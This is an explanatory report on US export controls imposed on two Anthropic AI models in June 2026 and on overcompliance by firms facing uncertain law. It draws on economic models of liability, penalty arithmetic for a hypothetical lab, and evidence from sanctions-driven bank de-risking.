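# Overcompliance by AI Labs under Export Controls and Its Effects on Global Safety Governance

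## Export controls on AI models and the meaning of overcompliance

Export controls are rules that require government permission before goods, software or technology go to certain foreign places or people. Governments have long applied them to machine tools, encryption software and advanced computer chips. In June 2026 the US government used them for the first time to restrict who could use an AI model. The order applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic.

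Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American citizens using Fable 5 in the United States were neither abroad nor foreign persons, but they lost access too. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers "to ensure compliance".

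The government could be responsible for the Ohio user's loss if it imposed an overbroad control, which is an order that goes further than its purpose or the government's legal powers support. The company could also be responsible through overcompliance, which means ending service that the order left lawful to avoid legal risk. Both can occur in one event, and the remedies differ because a court can strike down an overbroad order but will not usually make an overcompliant company serve anyone.

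### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian items with military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover nearly every item in the United States and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world. But an item "subject to the EAR" needs a licence only if another provision requires one because of the item, destination, recipient or use.

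A licence is BIS's authorisation for a particular export. In 2022, the chip designer Nvidia learned that it needed licences to send certain chips to China and Russia, but TechTarget reported that the government still authorised the exports Nvidia needed to develop its H100 chip until March 2023. Some licence requirements come close to a ban. Lutnick's letter cited BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, under which the bureau reviews applications with "a presumption of denial".

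The reach of the controls depends largely on who counts as foreign. BIS's *Part 772* defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. A Brazilian engineer in Seattle on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but would not be if she had a green card. The definition also covers companies not organised under US law and foreign government agencies, including Britain's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

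The law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, that country is generally the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under BIS's licensing guidelines, a company needs a licence for the release only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every country, so Anthropic's Canadian employees were in the same position as its Chinese employees.

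Part 734 also provides, according to BIS, that sending technology or software from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. This limit is relevant to the user in Ohio.

Most export controls are published rules, but an is-informed letter is an unpublished notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. BIS used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip exports, citing the risk that the chips would reach military users (Lowenstein Sandler, 2022). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often followed by public rules. They are also quick to issue. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not need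 formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### Weights, remote access and outputs

Export law may treat the parts of an AI model differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, access to the running model, and the content it produces.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Remote access means using the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers, as when a customer in Lyon types a question and reads the reply. An output is a single reply, which might be a soup recipe or a working program for breaking into a company's network.

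A licence requirement for model weights would not affect a customer in Lyon, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would affect the foreign employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous fault. A company might comply with a control on dangerous outputs by filtering requests for attack code while still answering everything else. Only a control on remote access would stop the customer in Lyon from asking the model harmless questions, and lawyers dispute whether remote access is an export.

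Even the legal status of model weights is unsettled. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule imposed export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's policy as non-enforcement. But in August 2026, Part 734 still contained a paragraph, worldwide in scope, on foreign-produced weights. Compliance officers therefore face a rule that the government has chosen not to enforce, with no guarantee that this choice will last.

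### Export controls and financial sanctions

Much of the writing on overcompliance concerns financial sanctions rather than export controls. A different department, the Treasury, administers sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), mostly under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In most modern sanctions, OFAC puts an individual, a company or a bank on a list, and Americans must then stop some or all dealings with it. Export controls usually apply to an item, and the exporter must consider where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

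Export controls and sanctions overlap in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, but that the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials". The government therefore may not have the same power under both statutes.

For overcompliance, the practical difference is what a company has to check. A bank can compare a customer's name with OFAC's list, however many false matches that produces. An AI lab under an order like Lutnick's has no such list and must learn the citizenship or immigration status of every user, which an email address and a payment card do not reveal. The government can avoid this difficulty by drafting an order that lists approved customers, since a lab can check a customer against a list in minutes. Commerce did this on 26 June, when it dropped the licence requirement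 for Mythos 5 for entities named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Measuring overcompliance

Overcompliance has no authoritative definition. Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, defines it broadly as refraining from an otherwise desirable transaction when sanctions do not require it, and includes concern for reputation among the causes. Turner (2025), in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, describes it as consciously avoiding lawful activity, whether the firm has calculated the risk or misunderstood the law. A narrower definition is more useful for AI labs, because they have many reasons besides legal risk to turn users away. Here, overcompliance means refusing or ending service that remains lawful under the applicable rule or order, in order to avoid legal risk.

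Three quantities make this measurable:

- what the law validly covers, meaning the users whom the statute and regulations let the government restrict for its stated purpose;
- what the official order says;
- what the company cuts.

An export control order is overbroad if it applies to users whom the law does not validly cover. Overcompliance occurs when a company, fearing legal consequences, cuts off users to whom the order does not apply.

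A hypothetical company has one million users. Of these, 600,000 are US citizens or permanent residents, 30,000 of whom live abroad. The other 400,000 are foreign persons, 50,000 of whom live in the United States. The law validly covers only 10,000 users, all in one foreign country, but the government orders the company to stop serving every foreign person. The company could shut the model down completely, or it could block all connections from outside the United States.

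| | Complete shutdown | Block by location |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users the law validly covers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users the order covers | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Users the company cuts | 1,000,000 | 380,000 |
| Overbroad control | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| Overcompliance | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Users the company serves in breach of the order | 0 | 50,000 |

Under the block by location, the company cuts off fewer people than the order covers. Yet it wrongly cuts off 30,000 Americans abroad and violates the order by leaving access open to 50,000 people in the United States. Comparing totals would miss both errors, so one has to compare which users are cut off with which users the order covers.

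Suppose the company shuts out all one million users because it cannot tell citizens from foreigners on the night the order arrives. It may argue that the order left it no choice, so the government should answer for the whole shutdown. This argument has some merit, since Mayer Brown reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. But 600,000 of the users were lawful to serve throughout, and the company may be able to identify them by the following month. It is better to count all 600,000 as overcompliance and then ask how many the company could have kept serving, at what cost and by what date. If it already held verified records for 200,000 Americans, it could have kept serving them without interruption. It could not have avoided cutting off the other 400,000 lawful users until it had a way to check them, and much of the blame for that belongs to an order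 with no notice period.

Some of these quantities are also easier to know than others. Outsiders can observe what a company cuts, and they can read an order once someone publishes or leaks it, though vague wording may leave a range of possible requirements. What the law validly covers can remain in dispute until a court rules. Lutnick's letter, for example, covered every foreign person in the world, whereas BIS's § 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses tied to a limited set of countries, among them China, Russia and Iran. That mismatch suggests an overbroad control but does not prove one, because Lutnick also relied on a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

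A company can overcomply by withdrawing too much as well as by refusing too many customers. In November 2020 the US government barred Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi. Turner recounts that some firms then ended other, still lawful business with the listed companies. A lab would do the same if an order named two of its models and it withdrew all of them. Anthropic instead kept its other models available. Verdier also counts a firm as overcomplying if it obeys sanctions that do not bind it, such as a European bank that follows American sanctions. Fewer such cases can arise under export controls, because the EAR apply to US-origin items abroad and so bind many foreign firms that handle them.

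Overcompliance is not necessarily misconduct. Verdier argues that it is a rational response to uncertain rules, and that governments may have good reasons to leave rules uncertain, since precise rules are easier to evade. Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"*, put more emphasis on the harm to the government itself, because companies' caution has at times undermined the foreign policy that the sanctions were meant to serve. Both views can be right, because a sensible choice for one firm can still defeat the purpose of the rule.

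### Telling legal caution from other motives

A lab that restricts access for business or safety reasons is not overcomplying, even if the restriction also reduces its legal risk. It may close its service in a country because fraud there costs more than sales bring in, block users it suspects of distillation (training a rival model on its model's answers to huge numbers of questions), or withdraw a model because its own tests show that the safeguards fail. Compliance costs are a less clear case. A lab that drops lawful customers because checking them is expensive is still reacting to the rule, since it would not otherwise need to check them.

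Whether legal risk caused a restriction depends on what the company would have done without that risk, which nobody can observe directly. A restriction imposed within hours of a government letter suggests a legal motive, unless the company had already planned it. The company's behavior after the legal risk ends is stronger evidence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce withdrew the June controls at the end of the month. A company that had acted only from legal fear should restore service soon after such a withdrawal, while one with commercial or security reasons would keep the restriction. Even prompt restoration is not conclusive, because the company may have used the interval to repair its safeguards.

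Which users a company cuts off can also suggest why it did so. Cuts driven by legal fear tend to follow legal categories such as citizenship, ownership and place of incorporation, whereas commercial cuts tend to follow revenue and support costs. Licence applications, requests to BIS for guidance and internal memos can show whether the company looked for a way to keep its lawful users. If a competitor with similar technology keeps serving those users under the same rule, the rule alone does not explain the cut.

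A company's own explanation deserves less weight than any of this. European law forbids European firms to comply with certain US sanctions, and Verdier, drawing on the legal scholar Emmanuel Breen, describes firms that leave Cuba or Iran because they fear US penalties but cite their reputation or the risk of money laundering. Breen calls this "covert compliance". An AI lab may be tempted to do the opposite and blame an export rule when the real reason is low revenue, because the rule is more comfortable to cite. If legal fear and a business reason would each have been enough to cause the same cut, the evidence may never separate them. Overcompliance can then be estimated only as a range, from zero to every lawful user the company dropped.

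## Economic models of firms facing uncertain law

Economists have modelled overcautious firms since at least the 1980s, mostly to study accidents, pollution and bank reporting. Their work helps explain why one lab might turn away lawful customers while another, under an equally vague order, might be careless.

### Uncertain legal standards

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied a firm that must choose how careful to be before it knows where the legal line is. They had worked out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

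The firm chooses a level of risky activity, x. It earns B(x) and causes harm L(x) to others, and it cares only about its average profit. A court later sets the highest lawful level. The firm does not know that level in advance, but it knows how likely each possible level is. F(x) is the chance that the court's limit turns out to be lower than x, which makes the firm liable. A liable firm pays for all the harm it caused, so its expected profit is

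P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The best level for society, x*, is where a little more activity would add as much harm as benefit. Whether the firm stays there depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the pull towards carelessness, since the firm may escape liability and so does not bear the whole cost of extra harm. The second term is the pull towards caution, since each bit of extra care lowers the chance of paying anything at all. If the total is negative, the firm overcomplies.

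Suppose a lab's screening admits some foreign users by mistake, and every thousand of them cause $1 million of harm. The best number to admit is 10,000, because at that point keeping out another thousand would cost the lab $1 million in lost business, as much as the harm this would prevent. The lab thinks a court will set the limit somewhere between 5,000 and 15,000, with every point equally likely. If the lab admits 10,000, it has a 50% chance of paying $10 million, an expected cost of $5 million. If it admits 9,000, it has a 40% chance of paying $9 million, an expected cost of $3.6 million. Tightening saves $1.4 million and costs about $1 million in lost business, so the lab tightens, even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

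The same lab can also end up too lax. If the line could fall anywhere from 0 to 30, moving from 10 to 9 would save only about $0.6 million, and the lab would loosen its screening. It would also loosen its screening if BIS chose half of all labs at random and charged each for the harm it caused, however careful it had been, because more care would reduce the charge but not the chance of being charged.

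The effect of legal uncertainty depends on the form of the penalty as well as its size. Calfee and Craswell show that if a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond the legal limit, uncertainty never makes it too careful, because a firm just over the limit owes almost nothing. A flat fine can make a firm either too careful or not careful enough. In the example, a flat fine of $10 million keeps the lab at the best level of caution. The traditional formula, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, gives a fine of $20 million and makes the lab too cautious.

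Export penalties are partly flat in this way. The usual maximum penalty for wrongly admitting one user is the same whether that user wants a recipe or attack code, although BIS can settle for less when the harm is small. Calfee and Craswell also show that a risk-averse firm will be even more cautious, which would apply to a young lab that one large penalty could bankrupt.

Craswell and Calfee say a firm overcomplies when it restricts its conduct more than is best for society, even if the law requires that much restriction. By that standard, a lab that does exactly what an overbroad order requires is overcomplying.

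Greater legal uncertainty does not reliably make firms more cautious. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm may respond by taking slightly more or slightly less care, but that its loss of profit is larger. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they add that this harm arises when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. The harm helps explain why big companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A lab might likewise prefer a strict order with a list of approved customers to a milder one it cannot interpret.

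### Crying wolf

Banks must tell the government about customers who may be laundering money. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts asks what happens when the fines for failing to report a launderer become very large.

His model has one bank and one transfer, which has a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay m to examine the transfer, and it then sees a warning sign that is usually but not always right. It can file a report at cost c. A report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is, and nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew. The government fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer. A bank that examines the transfer therefore expects to pay

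(1 − p)qIF + pc + m.

Here p is the chance that the bank files a report, q is the chance that an unreported transfer is laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer, and F is the fine.

If the fine is too low, the bank does not examine transfers. If the fine is above c/(qI), the bank reports even transfers that look innocent. Here c is the cost of a report, q is the probability that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering, and I is the probability that the government learns the truth about an unreported transfer. Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering, the warning sign is right 90% of the time, an examination costs $5, a report costs $50, and I is 1%. Fines between about $116,000 and $4.5 million then make the bank examine transfers and report only the suspicious ones. With a fine of $10 million, leaving an innocent-looking transfer unreported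 has an expected cost of $112, more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything.

If the bank reports every transfer, investigators learn nothing from the reports. In the model, prosecutions then fall back to the level they would have without fines, and society is worse off because it also pays for the useless reports. Takáts concludes, unusually, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates harder when the harm is greater and the bank responds to the fine and the investigation together.

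Takáts's evidence is consistent with his model but does not prove it. US fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and banks filed more and more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. A change in prosecutors' priorities could have produced the same pattern. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, comparing Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Moderate pressure can evidently improve reporting, which Takáts's model also allows, so the danger is pressure beyond some level that regulators cannot easily observe.

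An AI lab under an export order faces a similar imbalance. BIS can punish it for admitting a foreign person, but not for refusing an American. The main difference is that a bank can file a needless report for $50 and keep the customer, while a lab loses revenue when it refuses one. That loss restrains the lab as Takáts hoped a fee on reports would restrain banks.

### A lab with a million accounts

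Whether lost revenue is restraint enough depends on the numbers. An invented lab has 1,000,000 accounts, and foreign persons hold 40% of them. An order forbids it to serve those 400,000. Its screening wrongly admits 2% of them, or 8,000 accounts, and each counts as one violation. The US accounts will earn $30 million while the order lasts. The lab can shut the model down, or it can keep serving US users and accept the errors. Serving them pays if

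US earnings > chance of punishment × number of violations × penalty per violation.

With a penalty of $300,000 per violation, the lab could owe $2.4 billion. Since $30 million is 1.25% of that, serving US users is profitable only if the chance of punishment per violation is below 1.25%.

The $300,000 comes from the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, which sets the civil maximum at that sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjusted for inflation, the sum is now $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties*. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the price data for the adjustment, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) by Vought, the White House budget director. With a maximum of $374,474, the lab's break-even chance falls to 1.00%.

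| Case | Total penalty | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| $300,000 per violation | $2.4 billion | 1.25% |
| Current maximum, $374,474 | $3.0 billion | 1.00% |
| Current maximum, screening admits 0.5% | $749 million | 4.0% |
| Current maximum, screening admits 10% | $15.0 billion | 0.20% |
| Current maximum, US accounts earn $300 million | $3.0 billion | 10.0% |
| Proposed maximum, $1.2 million | $9.6 billion | 0.31% |
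| One settlement of $252 million | $252 million | 11.9% |
| Penalty equal to the $50 value of each account | $400,000 | Serving always pays |

The proposed maximum comes from a House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, and its Senate counterpart, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*. Both would also raise the alternative limit to four times the transaction's value. A House committee approved the House bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Peters, a BIS official, told Congress that existing fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to Lokmat Times.

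The last two rows of the table use much smaller totals. BIS (2026) told a congressional committee in February that it had just settled with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials for $252 million, the most the law allowed in the case and BIS's second-largest penalty of that type. A $3 billion penalty would be about twelve times that amount.

BIS's settlement guidelines, which it revised in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), widen the range further. In an ordinary case, the starting penalty is at most the value of the transaction, or half that if the company reports itself. The lab's US accounts bring in $50 each. If its foreign accounts are worth the same, 8,000 errors would cost it $400,000, and it should keep serving its US users even if punishment is certain. In an "egregious" case, the starting penalty can be as high as the statutory maximum, about 7,500 times as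 much.

BIS classifies a case mainly by recklessness, awareness and harm to national security. It also considers whether the company had prior notice, which a lab can hardly deny after receiving a letter that names its model. A lab that measures its own error rate may even be creating evidence that it knew about the violations. Such a lab's largest uncertainty may therefore be how BIS would classify its mistakes, rather than what the order means.

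Criminal penalties are higher, at up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. They apply only to wilful violations, so honest screening errors should not trigger them. But an executive who learns that foreign users are getting through and leaves the service running risks prison personally, while the $30 million goes to the company.

### Screening costs, deadlines and the regulator's goodwill

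The example so far leaves out the cost of screening. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI developers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. If passport checks cost the lab $8 million, only $22 million remains to set against the penalties, and the break-even chance at the current maximum penalty falls from 1.00% to 0.73%. If a fifth of US users also refuse to upload a passport, the lab loses another $6 million and the break-even chance falls to 0.53%.

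A short deadline has a much stronger effect. On the first evening the lab has no passport checks, so leaving the model on would mean serving all 400,000 foreign accounts. The theoretical maximum penalty is then about $150 billion, and serving them is profitable only if the chance of punishment is below 0.02%. Almost any lab would shut the model down, as Anthropic did. Its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026).

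The calculation changes once screening is ready. If the order lasts thirty days and the checks take ten days to build, the lab can still earn $20 million from US users, or $12 million after paying for the checks. It should reopen if it puts the chance of punishment below 0.40%. But the lab does not know at the start how long the order will last. If it expects the government to withdraw the order within two weeks, building the checks is a waste of money, so it will stay closed. A lab that repeatedly has good reason to expect the order to end soon can therefore stay closed for a long time.

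A lab also depends on the regulator for things other than this order. It may need licences for its next model, and BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, which typically suspends all of the company's export privileges for up to 180 days. If a punished lab would also lose $1 billion in future business, the break-even chance of punishment at the current maximum penalty falls from 0.73% to 0.55%. The effect is much larger if BIS treats the errors as ordinary ones. The fine is then trivial, but the lab should still shut down if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 2.2%.

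Wanting to keep officials' goodwill can also make a lab cautious when it is sure of the law. Officials may resent a company that reads their order narrowly, even if a court would agree with the reading, and clearer drafting would not help much with that. The same concern could also discourage overcompliance, since a government that wants American businesses to keep using American models may be annoyed by a complete shutdown.

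### Resellers

Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform or another company's app. Export law can apply to these resellers too. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to aid or permit a violation, or to sell or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

A reseller has less to gain than the lab. Suppose it handles 100,000 of the accounts, with the same mix of users and error rate, and keeps a tenth of the revenue. It earns $300,000 from US users and risks $300 million in penalties at the current maximum, so its break-even chance is 0.10%, a tenth of the lab's before screening costs. If both put the chance at 0.5%, the lab keeps serving and the reseller stops.

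Resellers may also copy one another. A small company without export lawyers might put the chance of punishment at 0.05% and stay open. Then a large competitor withdraws. The small company assumes that the competitor's lawyers found something, raises its estimate to 0.15%, and withdraws too. The next company now sees two withdrawals. But the first competitor may have withdrawn only because its margins were thin, in which case the other companies have learned nothing about the law. Higher prices would change the calculation for a company deciding whether to stay, but taking over the competitor's customers would not, because they would bring foreign users in the same proportion.

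This account of copying extends the models, and neither Craswell and Calfee nor Takáts tested anything like it. But it suggests that the most cautious large reseller could affect who keeps access more than the wording of the order does.

### How a safe harbour changes the choice

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish a firm for remaining errors if it takes stated steps. Suppose the lab expects a 2% chance of punishment at the current maximum. Its expected penalty is $60 million, well above the $22 million it would earn after paying for passport checks, so it shuts down. The government then promises not to punish any lab that checks passports in a specified way. Even if the lab sees a 10% chance that BIS will find fault with its checks and void the promise, its expected penalty falls to $6 million. The lab reopens and can restore service to 600,000 lawful users.

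In Craswell and Calfee's model, a firm inside a safe harbour gains nothing from extra care, because its chance of liability is already zero. Most firms would then do exactly what the safe harbour requires, so the level of care it requires matters a great deal. If the required checks cost $35 million, the lab will stay closed. If they are too weak, thousands of foreign users may get in with the law's protection.

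Clear steps are also easier to evade. Takáts notes that US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and launderers respond by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. Foreign users could similarly borrow an American's passport once they know the lab checks only passports. This objection is serious for a model that could help an attacker, because admitting a few of the wrong users may matter more than admitting thousands of harmless ones. A government could address it by excluding the most dangerous functions from the safe harbour.

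Takáts proposed something similar for banks, a guarantee that those with good reporting records would face no fines for a period. BIS's settlement guidelines offer less, because BIS decides how much credit to give for a sound compliance programme and for self-reporting. Until 2024 the guidelines contained fixed percentages for some reductions, such as up to 25% for a first violation, but BIS removed them because companies had come to treat them as entitlements. The change gave BIS more freedom to fit the penalty to the case but made penalties harder to predict.

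### Predictions

These models give several predictions that future orders could test:

- A lab should keep or restore service first for customers whose status it has already verified, such as large American companies, and last for free accounts that it knows only by an email address.
- A complete shutdown should narrow within weeks, once screening is ready. If it does not, the lab probably expects the order to end soon, fears the regulator's displeasure, or has a reason unrelated to the law.
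- Resellers should withdraw sooner than the lab and return later, especially those with thin margins.
- A higher statutory maximum should lead to more refusals only if labs believe that BIS will treat screening errors as egregious.
- Service should return soon after the government publishes a safe harbour. If labs stay closed although the required checks are cheap, fear of fines was not the main cause.

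A lab should not overcomply when it can identify its lawful users cheaply and in time, as it can if the order lists approved customers. It should also keep serving them if the revenue they bring in exceeds the expected penalty and the likely damage to its relations with the regulator. That is more plausible if the lab earns a lot per user or trusts BIS to treat honest errors as minor. If enforcement is rare and falls on careful and careless labs alike, Craswell and Calfee's model suggests that labs will instead screen too loosely and admit foreign users whom the order validly excludes.

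## Data on banks that cut off customers under sanctions

Banks have long decided whom to serve under the threat of US penalties. Most of the data on their decisions concern correspondent banking, in which one bank holds deposits for a foreign bank and makes international payments on its behalf.

When a furniture maker in Sarajevo sells chairs to a shop in Chicago, the two firms' banks usually hold no accounts with each other, so the payment goes through a large international bank, called a correspondent, where the Sarajevo bank has an account. Correspondents also provide letters of credit, which guarantee payment once the furniture maker proves it shipped the chairs. The correspondent knows the Sarajevo bank but has probably never dealt with the furniture maker, whose payments it must still check for money laundering and sanctions violations. If the correspondent decides the checks are not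 worth the trouble and closes the Sarajevo bank's account, the furniture maker may lose its American customer even though it did nothing wrong.

### BNP Paribas and the fear of fines

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions, and its penalties came to $8.97 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced For Conspiring To Violate The International Emergency Economic Powers*. Between 2004 and 2012 the bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities. Its staff removed Cuban names from payment messages and routed Sudanese payments through other banks to hide where they came from. New York's financial regulator also made BNP Paribas stop clearing dollars for a year in the business lines involved and part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating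 officer.

The size of the penalty surprised the industry. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for it, and the previous record, paid by HSBC in 2012, was $1.9 billion. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how other banks then revised their view of correspondent banking, which had always earned thin margins but had seemed safe. They now expected larger fines for mistakes and had to spend more on staff to prevent them.

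Verdier explains why many honest banks did not feel safe, even though BNP Paribas had broken the law deliberately and hidden it for years. Several foreign banks that removed names from payment messages told prosecutors that their own offices had already checked the payments, and that they only wanted to stop American banks from delaying them needlessly. Prosecutors rejected this defence, so other banks could conclude that operating close to the limits of the law might look like evasion.

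Settlements also required some banks to do more than sanctions law did. In its 2012 agreement with prosecutors, HSBC promised to screen against US sanctions lists "in all jurisdictions, in all currencies". If HSBC later refused a payment between two Asian companies that US law did not cover, it may have been keeping that promise. A count that treats every refusal beyond the sanctions statute as overcompliance will therefore be too high.

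### The decline in correspondent links

The best public figures come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks. It counted correspondents using data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. A bank counts as an active correspondent if it sent or received at least one payment message in the year. A bank that deals with several countries is counted once for each, so the figures measure links between banks and countries rather than the number of banks.

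The number of links fell in every region between 2011 and 2022, according to CPMI (2023):

| Region | All currencies | US dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% |
| Americas outside North America | −47.1% | −49.9% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% |
| Rest of Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% |
| North America | −19.4% | −19.1% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% |

Small and remote economies lost the most. Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Vanuatu, lost 63% of its links and 76% of those in dollars.

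The timing fits the view that the BNP Paribas case sped up a decline that had already begun. Africa lost 0.5% of its links in 2012, 1.5% in 2013, 3.2% in 2014 and 5.8% in 2016. Fear of American prosecutors should have reduced dollar links most, because the prosecutors' power over foreign banks rests largely on dollar payments that pass through the United States. Dollar links did fall most in Europe, but in four of Africa's five sub-regions, euro links fell further. In Eastern Africa, euro links fell by 55% and dollar links by 44%. Banks must have had other reasons for cutting links there too, such as thin profits or European rules on money laundering.

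Payments mostly kept growing as links between banks declined. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, found that links fell by 15.5% between 2011 and the end of 2017 while the number and value of payments rose. Albania lost 43% of its links by 2022, yet its payment messages more than doubled. Bangladesh lost 30%, and the value of its payments quadrupled. Afghanistan is an exception, with links down 66% and messages down 93%, but the declines there have obvious causes besides banking.

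These totals suggest that losing correspondents often does little damage, since a bank that drops from ten correspondents to six can send its payments through the remaining six. But longer payment chains may inflate the totals, because SWIFT records an extra message when a payment has to pass through three banks instead of two, and CPMI could not identify such chains. National totals also don't show who lost service. A few large exporters could account for all the growth while hundreds of small ones lost their foreign customers.

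### Effects on exporters

Borchert and colleagues looked for those small exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They asked 23 local banks how many correspondent banks they had lost and when, mapped the local banks' branches, and matched the branches to firms in the same village, town or city. Their main sample contained 23,751 exporters in 706 places.

They then compared exporters in places where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with exporters in places where no branch had yet lost one. They matched each affected firm with one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the loss caused any gap that opened afterward.

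Borchert and colleagues found that affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Their export revenue was 53% lower after two years, and higher domestic sales made up only part of the difference. They also employed 3.3% fewer people within a year and 11.8% fewer after four.

Borchert and De Haas have since revised the long-term figure in a column published by IPP Media, *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). This time they compared firms by whether their own main bank had lost a correspondent. The likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, by which time export revenue was 57% lower. The effects were largest for small and young firms and for customers of banks that had few correspondents to begin with. The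 latest version, *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, is due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*. It keeps the main result and also reports that some firms closed.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The sample has thousands of firms but only 23 banks, and when one bank loses a correspondent, firms in many towns are affected at once. Under one of the two statistical methods in the 2023 version, the groups also differed slightly before any loss had occurred. But the researchers found a similar pattern in trade statistics for 17 countries in the region. In the year after the BNP Paribas fine, export growth was about 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. Export growth had averaged 15% beforehand.

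Individual firms can suffer large losses even while payment totals rise. The study gives a workshop with ten employees as much weight as a car manufacturer, while the totals depend mostly on large firms. Cutting off a class of customers can therefore cause severe harm that barely shows up in national figures.

The study measures the harm to exporters, most of whom were presumably lawful customers, but it does not show that the correspondent banks overcomplied. Some may have had good reason to distrust the local banks they dropped.

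### Legal fear and low profit

The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen organisations. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, Rosenberg (2023) summarised the strategy's main finding, that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. Treasury also named reputation, appetite for risk, unclear regulatory expectations and the burden of complying with rules, including sanctions, as factors.

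Treasury included the cost of checking customers for money laundering in profitability, as the law firm Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* points out. That cost depends heavily on what the government demands, so defining profitability this broadly makes banks' decisions seem more like ordinary business and the government appear less responsible for them. Treasury also said it had limited authority over causes that lie in banks' business decisions.

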